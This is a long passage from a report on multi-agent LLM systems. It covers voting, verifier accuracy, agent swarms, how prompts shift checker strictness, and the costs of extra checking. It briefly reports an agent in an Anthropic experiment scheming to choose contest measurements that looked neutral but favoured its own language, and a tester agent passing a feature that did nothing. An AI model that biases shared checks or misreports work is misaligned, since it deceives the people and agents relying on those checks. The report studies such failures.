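When Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the answers, the verifiers did better than the vote on all four sets. When GPT-4o wrote them, the verifiers tied with the vote on GPQA and did slightly worse on the other three sets. The first two sets had 300 test questions each and the last two had 100 each, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Across all eight models that wrote answers, the verifiers beat the vote in 25 of 32 comparisons.

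The verifiers helped weak models most. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B scored 36.7% with verifiers and 25.7% with a vote. These verifiers were much stronger than Mistral-7B, so they contributed knowledge it lacked.

Lifshitz and colleagues also tested verifiers built from the same model that wrote the answers. On most question sets, this was still more accurate than using a single answer. But averaged over two models and four question sets, it was only about 0.4 points more accurate than a plain vote, so almost all of the benefit of these self-checks could have come from voting.

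They also compared a varied set of verifiers with repeated calls to the single best one. Across four models, the varied set was more accurate by an average of 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA. The GPQA results ranged from a gain of 8 points for GPT-4o-mini to a loss of 6 for Gemini-1.5-Pro.

This experiment measures how well a group selects from several answers, which is only part of reliability. The system returns the candidate with the most approvals even if most verifiers reject it, so the results don't show how often a group would approve a wrong answer in a validation loop. Selection also can't help when all 16 candidates are wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models have much less room to improve on these questions.

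### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for voting. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models that wrote out the whole list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

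In MAKER, each agent makes a single move. Its prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers.

Several agents attempt each step separately, and the system keeps asking for answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes. With $k = 3$, a score of 3–0 settles the step, but 3–1 requires at least one more vote. Suppose each agent is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong agents give the same answer, which is the worst case for a vote. If errors are independent, the right answer wins with probability

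$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

An agent that is right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. If a group of such agents accepts an answer only when it leads by three votes, the group makes a mistake about once in a million steps, which gives it a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on roughly one step in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

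MAKER also discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and generates a replacement. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to write long, circular answers. Once an answer passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to around 10%. Such answers were rare, so removing them barely changed the average error rate.

The discarding rule mattered more for errors that agents shared. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, there were many more of these double errors. Discarding these answers instead removed some of the double errors. A few steps were still unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

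MAKER finished the puzzle without an error, which is a direct measurement of reliability and strong evidence about individual steps. If the steps are treated as separate trials, the error rate per step is below 2.9 per million with 95% confidence. Patel and colleagues claimed a similar rate for the Six Sigma Agent, but they calculated it from a formula rather than by counting errors. MAKER's result is much weaker evidence about the puzzle as a whole, because one successful run can't show how often another run would succeed.

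Several features of the puzzle suit this method. Once the strategy is fixed, every step has exactly one right answer, and a program can check whether answers are identical without a language model to judge which ones agree. Each agent can work from the current position of the disks without reading the history of the puzzle. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step and could measure the error rate on a sample before deciding how large a lead in the vote to require.

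Small steps also keep voting affordable. If each agent made $m$ moves instead of one, two agents would cast the same vote only if all $m$ moves matched. For a puzzle of $s$ moves, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)},$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating one move. With $p$ at 99% and the same required lead, assigning 100 moves to each agent makes the whole job about 2.7 times as expensive as assigning one. Assigning 1,000 makes it about 23,000 times as expensive.

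The agents' prompts contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the agents didn't have to work it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a very long set of instructions. In an early extension, agents also decided how to break a problem down, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Summarizing a clinical trial is harder to handle this way, because the task has no obvious list of steps and two good summaries rarely use the same words.

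### Dividing a task among agents

In many swarms, agents work on different parts of a task instead of repeating the same part. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. Its latest version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, up from 180 in an earlier version, and uses six task sets, up from four. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

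In the independent groups, agents worked without communicating, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised groups, a coordinating agent handed out the work, cross-checked the results and combined them. The other two arrangements were discussion among equals and a mix of coordination and discussion. The table shows average success rates for a single agent, independent groups and centralised groups. Three of the figures for independent groups are approximate because they were calculated from rounded percentage changes.

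| Task set | One agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Groups of agents performed between 81% better and 70% worse than a single agent, with an average change of −0.3%. The agents' records help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks were much shorter. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another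 to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The messages between them took effort that a single agent could spend on the task.

The study is best known for its figures on "error amplification", but it uses this term for two different quantities. One compares how often a group and a single agent fail:

$$A_{\text{task}}=\frac{1-P_{\text{group}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}},$$

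where $P$ is the share of tasks completed successfully. A value above 1 means that the group fails more often. Kim, Gu and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. If the six rows of the table count equally, it is 1.14 for independent groups and 1.03 for centralised ones. It also varies a lot between tasks, from 0.57 for centralised groups in financial analysis to 1.92 for independent groups in Minecraft.

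The other quantity is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The estimate is 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures can't be ratios of a group's wrong answers to a single agent's, because a single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks, so no group could fail even twice as often.

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's article about the earlier version, Kim and Liu (2026) defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and reported that independent groups "amplified errors by 17.2x". These groups failed only about 14% more often than a single agent, so the figure does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

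The larger figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of wasted work. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the paper records no coordination failures for them, yet they score highest for extra work caused by such failures. This score also didn't significantly predict success by itself in the paper's statistical model ($p = 0.66$).

There is some evidence that central checking reduces certain mistakes. Agents left out or forgot established facts in 24.1% of cases in independent groups and 8.3% in centralised ones. The rates for contradictions were 16.8% and 9.1%. But the coordinator also divided the work and combined the results, and the study had no coordinator that did these jobs without checking, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the checks. Even with fewer of these mistakes, centralised groups completed more tasks than a single agent only in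 financial analysis.

Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and they call this their most robust finding. The latest version of their paper added two task sets, software issues and command-line tasks, and the rule correctly predicted whether extra agents would help in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. But each success rate in those combinations comes from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

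The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on extra agents becoming less useful as the single agent improves, but this effect is not statistically significant in the stricter analysis, which allows for similarities between results from the same task set. That analysis does still show that groups tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. Some results also go against the rule. A single agent completed only 34% of the command-line tasks, but centralised groups did worse. On the office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and groups that used discussion did slightly better, at 66%.

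The main comparison used at most four agents. A smaller test of two Gemini models used up to nine. The older Gemini-2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and Gemini-2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Combining different models under a coordinator didn't help. On web research, these mixed groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model.

### A search for software vulnerabilities

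Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a much larger group of 45 agents that searched for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had the same prompt and a shared forum, and each had its own virtual machine. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different parts of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

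The swarm found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But the independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside them. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding within those directories. Much of the swarm's lead therefore came from using more tokens and being free to search wherever it expected to find vulnerabilities.

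These numbers measure how much a search finds. They don't show how much peer review helped, because Anthropic doesn't report how many false findings the reviewers removed or how many real ones they wrongly rejected, and it didn't run the same swarm without peer review. The swarm's agents also built tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, which could have increased the number of findings even if the reviews had no effect.

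The two searches had only 12 findings in common, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. If the swarm found about 133 vulnerabilities in the core directories, and the two searches were independent, the same method gives an estimate of $133 \times 21 / 12$, or about 230, in those directories. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that both searches missed many. Peer review can't find these missed vulnerabilities, because reviewers only see what another agent has submitted.

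Anthropic also varied the number of agents in an experiment where agents had to depend on one another's work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which take effect only when merged. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the decline was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, swarms built on these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Many proposed changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

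Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate when its agents shared files. All the models built bad games, so a high merge rate showed only that the agents could avoid interfering with one another.

### Which tasks gained from more agents

Groups did best when each agent could finish its part without waiting for the others or undoing their work. One agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news, and an agent that misses a software vulnerability doesn't stop the next agent from finding one. But in Minecraft, each action changes what is possible next, and in a shared code base, one agent's change can make another's unusable.

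Every move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the previous one, so MAKER's result seems to be an exception. MAKER used the extra agents to repeat each step, and settled that step before starting the next, instead of dividing the moves among agents working at the same time. Each new agent received the complete position of the disks. The Minecraft groups split a short task into parts and then had to exchange information that a single agent would already have had. This suggests that a long sequence of steps can benefit from more agents if everything needed for the next step fits into a short, exact message.

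Voting also worked well when a program could tell whether two answers matched, as with hazard codes and disk moves. Agents that write a financial analysis or a summary will rarely produce identical text, so voting on their answers requires combining them in a more error-prone way.

Adding agents can only help when a single agent makes mistakes. The largest gains were on financial analysis, where a single agent failed about two-thirds of the time, and for weak models paired with stronger verifiers. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on the hazard pages, so the vote could not improve on it, and in the one acetone case the vote replaced GPT-5-mini's correct answer with a wrong one.

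## How far do system prompts change what agents check?

An operator can use a system prompt to set a checker's role, its criteria, which sources it opens, how readily it rejects claims and when it stops. Suppose a news article says that a clinical trial enrolled 412 patients. The prompt "Check that this sentence is accurate" leaves nearly all of those choices to the model. The operator can settle most of them by writing "Open the trial's registry entry, compare its enrolment figure with the one in the sentence, and reject the sentence if they differ." A checker that follows this second prompt will catch a mistyped figure in the article, as long as the registry has the right number.

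Rewording a prompt can't give the model a fact it has neither learned nor been shown. Calling the checker an expert in clinical trials doesn't tell it how many patients enrolled in a particular trial. If it can't reach the trial registry, the more detailed prompt can at best make it report that it couldn't check. The gain from rewriting a prompt therefore depends on how much knowledge and evidence the checker left unused under the old one.

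An agent may not act on evidence even when the evidence is good. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, agents that had proposed unsafe actions on a software system received another view of the system and one chance to change their plans. Of 192 unsafe proposals, 92.2% were still unsafe after the agents saw a view based on the same underlying data, and 69.8% after they saw an independent copy. The copy was sometimes out of date too, so the agents didn't cause every failure.

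### One sentence about version numbers

Zheng and colleagues also found a mistake in their own prompts. In a pilot, the prompts led both verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to treat any version change as a failure. But some of the actions they judged, such as moving a database's structure from version 4 to version 5, are supposed to change a version. The researchers added one sentence saying that a version difference alone is not a reason to reject, then kept the prompt fixed for the main experiment. They don't report how much the sentence changed either verifier's error rates.

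The two models come from different companies, yet using a second model gave no protection against this mistake. The mistake showed up in the pilot because the verifiers rejected valid actions. A prompt that makes verifiers approve too much is harder to catch, since people rarely recheck work that has passed.

The new sentence may not have fully solved the problem. In the later test on a real database, Phi-4-mini rejected almost every proposed change to the database's structure, whichever source it read. The two-model vote on shared data completed only 7% of those changes safely. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the rejections.

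Zheng and colleagues altered the verifiers' prompts again to see whether their safety results would hold. The share of scenarios that ended in an unsafe action rose from 1.9% to 2.2%. Both figures are for a system whose controller chooses among several kinds of check and, with the original prompts, passed 31.4% of scenarios to a human. The moderate change of wording therefore had little effect on the safety of the whole system, but the verifiers could still have made more mistakes that the program-based checks or the human caught.

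### Job titles and hierarchies

Anthropic compared three prompts in its game-building swarms. The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Anthropic reports that the prompts "did not make much difference", but the choice of model did.

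This is weak evidence about checking. Anthropic measured how many changes the agents merged and how much they edited one another's files. A team of play testers could have found more faults without anyone fixing them, and these measures would not show it. Anthropic also published only averages over the three prompts.

Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understood in the abstract that agreement isn't necessarily evidence, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". This suggests prompting might help, but Anthropic reports no version of the lying-scout experiment in which the prompt warned the listener. A general warning could also backfire in the hiring experiment.

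*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) reports a larger effect from prompts in ChatDev, a popular multi-agent system whose agents play roles in a software company. The researchers rewrote ChatDev's prompts to define each role and the hierarchy more clearly, and its success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. When they instead changed the order of work so that it could loop back for another review, the rate rose to 40.6%.

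Of 32 tasks that required a whole program, ChatDev succeeded on 8 originally, 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the loop. The study's largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, therefore came with the loop, not with the prompts alone. The three extra successes with the new prompts could also be luck. In AG2, another of the systems, the researchers divided mathematics problems among a solver, a coder and a verifier. This produced a significant gain with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4.

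The study also found that verifiers often made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled, although their prompts told them to be thorough. Unlike "be thorough", an instruction such as "Start the program, make an illegal move and confirm that the program rejects it" specifies what the verifier must do, and the record will show whether it did.

### Stricter is not the same as better

Many prompts for reviewers mainly ask for more suspicion. To see what that can achieve, suppose a verifier gives each output a suspicion score and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. Wrong outputs tend to get higher scores, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

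$$d'=z(\text{share of wrong outputs rejected})-z(\text{share of right outputs rejected}).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(80\%)=0.84$. A verifier that rejects 80% of wrong outputs and approves 90% of right ones has a $d'$ of $z(80\%)+z(90\%)=0.84+1.28=2.12$. A prompt that only lowers the verifier's threshold for rejecting makes it reject more of both groups and leaves $d'$ unchanged.

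The table applies this to 100 outputs, 70 right and 30 wrong. The first four rows show the same verifier at different thresholds. In the last row, the verifier is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, perhaps because it has a better source.

| Verifier | Wrong outputs approved | Right outputs rejected | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt | 14.2 (47%) | 1.4 (2%) | 17% |
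| Original prompt | 6.0 (20%) | 7.0 (10%) | 8.7% |
| Strict prompt | 1.5 (5%) | 22.1 (32%) | 3.0% |
| Very strict prompt | 0.3 (1%) | 40.6 (58%) | 1.0% |
| Better source | 3.0 (10%) | 3.5 (5%) | 4.3% |

The strict prompt stops 4.5 more wrong outputs but rejects 15 more right ones. This makes approved outputs more reliable, which may be worth the loss if a wrong output could harm someone. The better source reduces both kinds of mistake, but an operator who counts only the errors caught would still prefer the very strict prompt.

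*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether reviewers notice that a clause is no longer in force. A reviewer's score is the share of faults it catches minus the share of correct answers it flags, so a reviewer that flags everything scores zero. The reviewer also has to name the outdated clause and give the right reason. Otherwise, one that always objects to something would get credit for objecting to a wrong answer on irrelevant grounds.

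The subtracted score still depends partly on the threshold. In the table, it is 70 points with the original prompt, 63 with the strict one and 41 with the very strict one, although $d'$ is the same for all three. A small change in this score could therefore come from the threshold alone. The $d'$ measure corrects for this only as far as the bell-curve assumption holds, so it is best to report both error rates as well.

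Some checkers reject everything, so their verdicts carry no information. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined programs that models had written to check agents' work. In each condition of one test, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every case they saw, right or wrong. These programs caused more than 93% of all false rejections. The solution is to replace them, not to make all 222 more lenient, because most of the others rarely rejected a right answer.

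Phi-4-mini, the stricter verifier in Zheng and colleagues' simulation, was also worse than Qwen3-4B at telling safe proposals from unsafe ones when both read the independent source. Qwen3-4B scored a randomly chosen safe proposal as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one 67% of the time, compared with 54% for Phi-4-mini and 50% for guessing. This measure doesn't depend on how strict a verifier's threshold is.

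### Sceptical and lenient instructions

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, measured how a single added sentence affected verifiers that looked for errors in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators had already marked these solutions. The added sentence encouraged leniency by stating that such solutions very rarely contain subtle errors, and that reviewers get more criticism for false reports than for missed errors.

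With this sentence, the rate at which Ministral-3-14B rejected correct solutions fell by 13.9 percentage points, from about 69%. Qwen3.6-27B's rate fell by 4.1 points, from about 19%. The effect on a third model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was too small to distinguish from zero. A sentence that encouraged strictness raised that model's false rejections by 12.3 points, but a plain restatement, used as a control, raised them by 6.8. Part of the strict sentence's effect may therefore come from adding any sentence at all. Two Gemma models barely responded to any of the three sentences, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

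The paper reports only false rejections for these sentences, so it doesn't show whether the models also approved more wrong solutions or became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It reports both error rates for a subtler change, in which the researchers put an earlier exchange into the verifier's context before some reviews. In that exchange, the same model had reviewed a different solution and then answered a request to correct it. The instructions for the new review stayed the same.

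| Model | Wrong solutions approved, without → with the exchange | Right solutions rejected, without → with the exchange | d′, without → with the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.2% → 9.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.23 → 2.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.9% → 11.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.1% → 4.3% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 |

The last column is calculated from the other two using the formula above. All three models became more lenient, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no gain in discrimination distinguishable from zero. They tested each model with five wordings of the review request, and in all 15 combinations the false rejection rate was lower after the earlier review than after an unrelated exchange of similar length, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. A validation loop that keeps one agent in the same context while it reviews and repairs builds up this kind of history,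 so the agent's standard may drift even if nobody changes the prompt.

Ministral's results also show that a low false approval rate can be misleading. It approved the fewest wrong solutions of the three models, but it had the lowest $d'$ and rejected more than two-thirds of the correct ones. One of the researchers examined 50 of these false rejections by hand and found no defensible basis for 41 of them. In one of the 41, Ministral's output described a multiplication as correct but then objected to how the units were set out.

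More leniency was an improvement for Ministral in this test, but whether leniency helps depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The earlier exchange led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to approve 3.5 more of every hundred right solutions and 1.6 more of every hundred wrong ones. If right and wrong solutions are equally common, this does more harm than good when a false approval is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a false rejection.

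Some prompts also told the verifier what would happen after the review. Saying whether the verifier or another model would make the repairs changed the false rejection rate by less than half a point. Qwen3.6-27B's rate of rejecting correct solutions was about 3 points higher when it was told it would have to repair the solution only if it reported an error than when it was told it would have to repair it in any case. A reviewer trying to avoid work would have rejected fewer. On the two Qwen models, whenever these sentences had a statistically reliable effect on discrimination, they reduced it.

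Letting the models reason at length before answering had a much larger effect than any of these sentences. False rejections fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 23.2% to 5.9% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while the models used about 18 times as many output tokens. The comparison is rough because the token limits also differed. Even with this reasoning, the models became more lenient after the earlier review exchange and showed no sign of getting better at telling correct work from incorrect work.

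Whether a verifier should be more suspicious depends on which mistake it tends to make. These models rejected too many right solutions in mathematics. In *Verification Mirage*, models that checked their own answers to medical-image questions instead approved too many wrong ones. The odds of a mistaken check were about 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones. At that ratio, a verifier that rejected 1% of right answers would approve about 36% of wrong ones. A sceptical prompt could help more there, although a model that has misread the image may simply reject more answers, both right and wrong.

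One developer's account from March 2026 illustrates how hard it is to separate the effect of telling an agent to be suspicious from the effect of other changes to its prompt. The developer had five agents build an online marketplace, including a project manager, a programmer and a tester. After the tester passed a logging feature that recorded nothing, the developer rewrote the prompts so that the project manager distrusted its colleagues. The project manager then found more than 40 untranslated phrases on pages that the tester had declared finished. But its new prompt also named several untranslated pages, so it had been given evidence as well as a reason to be suspicious. The developer acknowledges not having isolated the cause, and doesn't report how many false alarms the project manager raised.

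### When every checker has the same prompt

Every copy of a checker's prompt omits the same criteria. Suppose 10 of every 100 claims in a medical summary are wrong: four misquote a figure, three rely on results that a later study has corrected, and three overstate what the trial showed. Each checker catches 80% of errors of the types listed in its prompt and none of the others. It also rejects 5% of correct claims, and one checker's rejection is enough to reject a claim. The checkers' chance mistakes are independent.

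| Checkers | Wrong claims left | Right claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three that look for misquoted figures | 6.0 | 14.3% |
| Three that each look for a different kind of error | 2.0 | 14.3% |
| One that looks for all three kinds | 2.0 | 5% |
| Three that look for all three kinds | 0.1 | 14.3% |

Giving the checkers different criteria removes most of the blind spot, but so does giving one checker the full list. Specialists are worth the extra computation only if a single agent checks less carefully when its list is long, or rejects more correct claims when it has more reasons to object. The best row uses the same prompt for all three checkers, so identical prompts do little harm if they cover every kind of error. Copies of one model would probably leave more than 0.1 wrong claims, because their misses are unlikely to be independent.

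The evidence for giving checkers different roles is modest. In the multi-verifier experiment by Lifshitz and colleagues, a varied set of verifiers beat repeated calls to the best one by only one or two points on average. AG2's solver, coder and verifier improved accuracy with one model but not with another. Both tests measured final accuracy rather than how often the checkers missed the same error, so they don't show directly whether different roles keep checkers from missing the same errors.

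An operator can't list a kind of error that nobody has thought of. A prompt can ask each checker to work out for itself how a claim might be wrong, but copies of one model may well think of the same possibilities. Past failures are a better source of criteria. The version-change sentence came from studying the verifiers' mistakes in a pilot, and an operator can collect mistaken approvals in the same way.

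Who chooses the criteria also matters. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a contest for the best-performing version. The agent assigned to Rust then considered which measurements would look neutral to the others but favour Rust. An agent whose prompt gives it a stake in the result can bias a check in this way even if every measurement is accurate, so the operator should set the criteria before the agents see the candidates.

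## Is the extra checking worth its cost, and how can an operator tell?

In the earlier example of checkers in series, 10 of every 100 claims were wrong, including 5 that no checker could detect. The first check removed 4 errors, the second 0.8 and the third 0.16. Suppose checking a claim costs half as much as producing one. The first check of all 100 claims then costs as much as producing 50 claims, or 12.5 claims for each error removed. Later checks cost slightly less, because earlier ones have rejected some claims, but they remove far fewer errors.

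| Check | Cost, in claims | Errors removed | Correct claims rejected | Cost per error removed | Same, with human review of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 4 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 23 |
| Second, same kind | 46 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 57 | 89 |
| Third, same kind | 43 | 0.16 | 4.1 | 270 | 402 |
| Second, with an independent source | 137 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 29 | 38 |

For the last column, we assume that a person looks at every rejected claim and restores the correct ones. We also assume that this review costs ten times as much as an ordinary check, as Zheng and colleagues did in their simulation. If the harm from an undetected error equals the cost of producing 50 claims, the first check is worth its cost, but a second one of the same kind isn't.

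In the bottom row, the second checker is replaced with one that opens an independent source and catches 80% of all the remaining errors, including those the first checker could never detect. This check costs three times as much as an ordinary one, again using the simulation's ratio, but it removes six times as many errors as another copy of the first checker would, so it costs half as much per error removed.

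Checks also take time. In Zheng and colleagues' test on a real database, a vote by two models took about 6 seconds, more than half of it spent loading the models on a small computer, while checks by a program took milliseconds. Running three checks at once shortens the wait, but every checker then checks every claim, which raises the total from 139 claim checks to 150.

### One agent with the same budget

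The tokens used for a check could instead go to more work by the first agent. In the earlier example, one check followed by a retry left 6.4 errors per hundred claims. If the first agent could get below 6.4 by using the same number of tokens for its own reasoning, that would be a better use of them. Anchan and Sen account for this tradeoff in their model by counting the verifier and any retry against the same budget as the agent's own work.

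Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win an equal-budget comparison. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a group pass to one another. The messages are computed from $C$, so by a standard result called the data processing inequality

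$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of a clinical trial can leave out the enrolment figure, but it can't add information that wasn't in the documents. An ideal reader of the documents can therefore always do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

The argument doesn't cover a checker that brings in new evidence, for instance by opening the trial registry. It also assumes the single agent makes full use of its context, however long. When Tran and Kiela masked or replaced parts of the single agent's context, heavy damage reversed the ranking of the single-agent and multi-agent systems.

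Anchan and Sen found that long context can cause failures even when it is undamaged. They gave the open model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its rate of wrong numbers hardly changed, from 5.5% to 6.0%, but it left out the answer line its instructions required in 25.5% of responses, compared with none when the context was short.

In their model, dividing a long task among fresh agents improves reliability once a long context does more harm than the handovers. They illustrate this with an agent reconciling a ledger, whose failure rate per transaction rises from about 1% when its context is short to 5% by the 22nd transaction. If each handover lowers the chance of success by about 2%, one agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of fresh agents does better on longer ones. They then measured both effects for gpt-oss-20b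 on a similar task and predicted that the chain would do better from 10 transactions. It did better at 20, 50 and 100, but they tried no ledger short enough to test whether a single agent does better below 10.

The same model gives a condition for when to take several answers in parallel and when to let one agent think longer. As the budget grows, the error of a vote approaches the floor $F$, the share of questions on which most agents fail together. The error of a single agent approaches its own limit, $\varepsilon_\infty$, which more thinking can't reduce. With a large enough budget, voting wins if

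$$F<\varepsilon_\infty,$$

and thinking wins if the inequality is reversed. In the earlier common-shock example, $F$ is 3%. Voting eventually wins if longer thinking can't get the error below 5%, and loses if thinking can bring it down to 2%. For a small budget, the operator has to compare the two directly. Three votes leave 5.0% error in this example, so they are the better choice if tripling one agent's thinking leaves more than that.

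### What counts as an equal budget

Counting calls to a model understates the cost of a discussion, because agents have to read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers would use as many tokens as a debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds:

$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r.$$

Here $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but if each answer is as long as the prompt ($r=0.5$), the debate uses as many tokens as 35 separate answers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) compared several ways of organising GPT-5.5 agents to prove results in theoretical computer science, with matched numbers of calls. An arrangement in which agents planned the work used about five times the input tokens and nine times the output tokens of a plain discussion. It solved 72 of 398 problems in a single run, compared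 with 60 for the discussion.

An operator doesn't always need to match spending exactly to compare a group of agents with a single agent. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, a group has shown a real advantage if it beats a single agent that spent at least as much. If a single agent does as well as the group without spending more, the group has no advantage over the best use of that budget.

### What the comparisons found

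*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that automatically design groups of agents, choosing their roles and how they communicate. It compared each framework with a majority vote over five separate answers from one model. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy and the total cost for each test. Of the six frameworks, it includes only the most accurate one on each test.

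| Test | One answer | Vote of five | Best automated framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repairs) | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |

With GPT-5, the vote beat the framework in 19 of the 24 comparisons on these tests, and all five exceptions were in advanced mathematics. Jwalapuram and colleagues report that voting was often more accurate at under a tenth of the cost, but it cost that little in only four of these comparisons, and the framework was cheaper in nine. Some of the higher costs also include a one-off search for a good design, which would cost less per question the longer the operator used the design. The vote's scores are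 the best the researchers observed, which gives it a small advantage.

The vote wasn't always worth the cost either. On GPQA-Diamond, it cost more than six times as much as a single answer and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

The agents' records help explain why the frameworks gained so little. In one of them, DyLAN, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases, so they had little to discuss. Another, MAS-Zero, ran several rounds of redesign, but its verifier tended to pick answers near the start of the list and picked one from the later rounds less than 15% of the time.

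Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that should suit a group. Each problem gives price tables for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors, and asks which investor could have reached a profit target first or last. GPT-5 with voting scored 57.0% and cost $478. A group designed by the researchers scored 96.5% and cost $555. One of its agents worked out what the question asked, and others found the relevant trades and calculated the profits for each investor separately.

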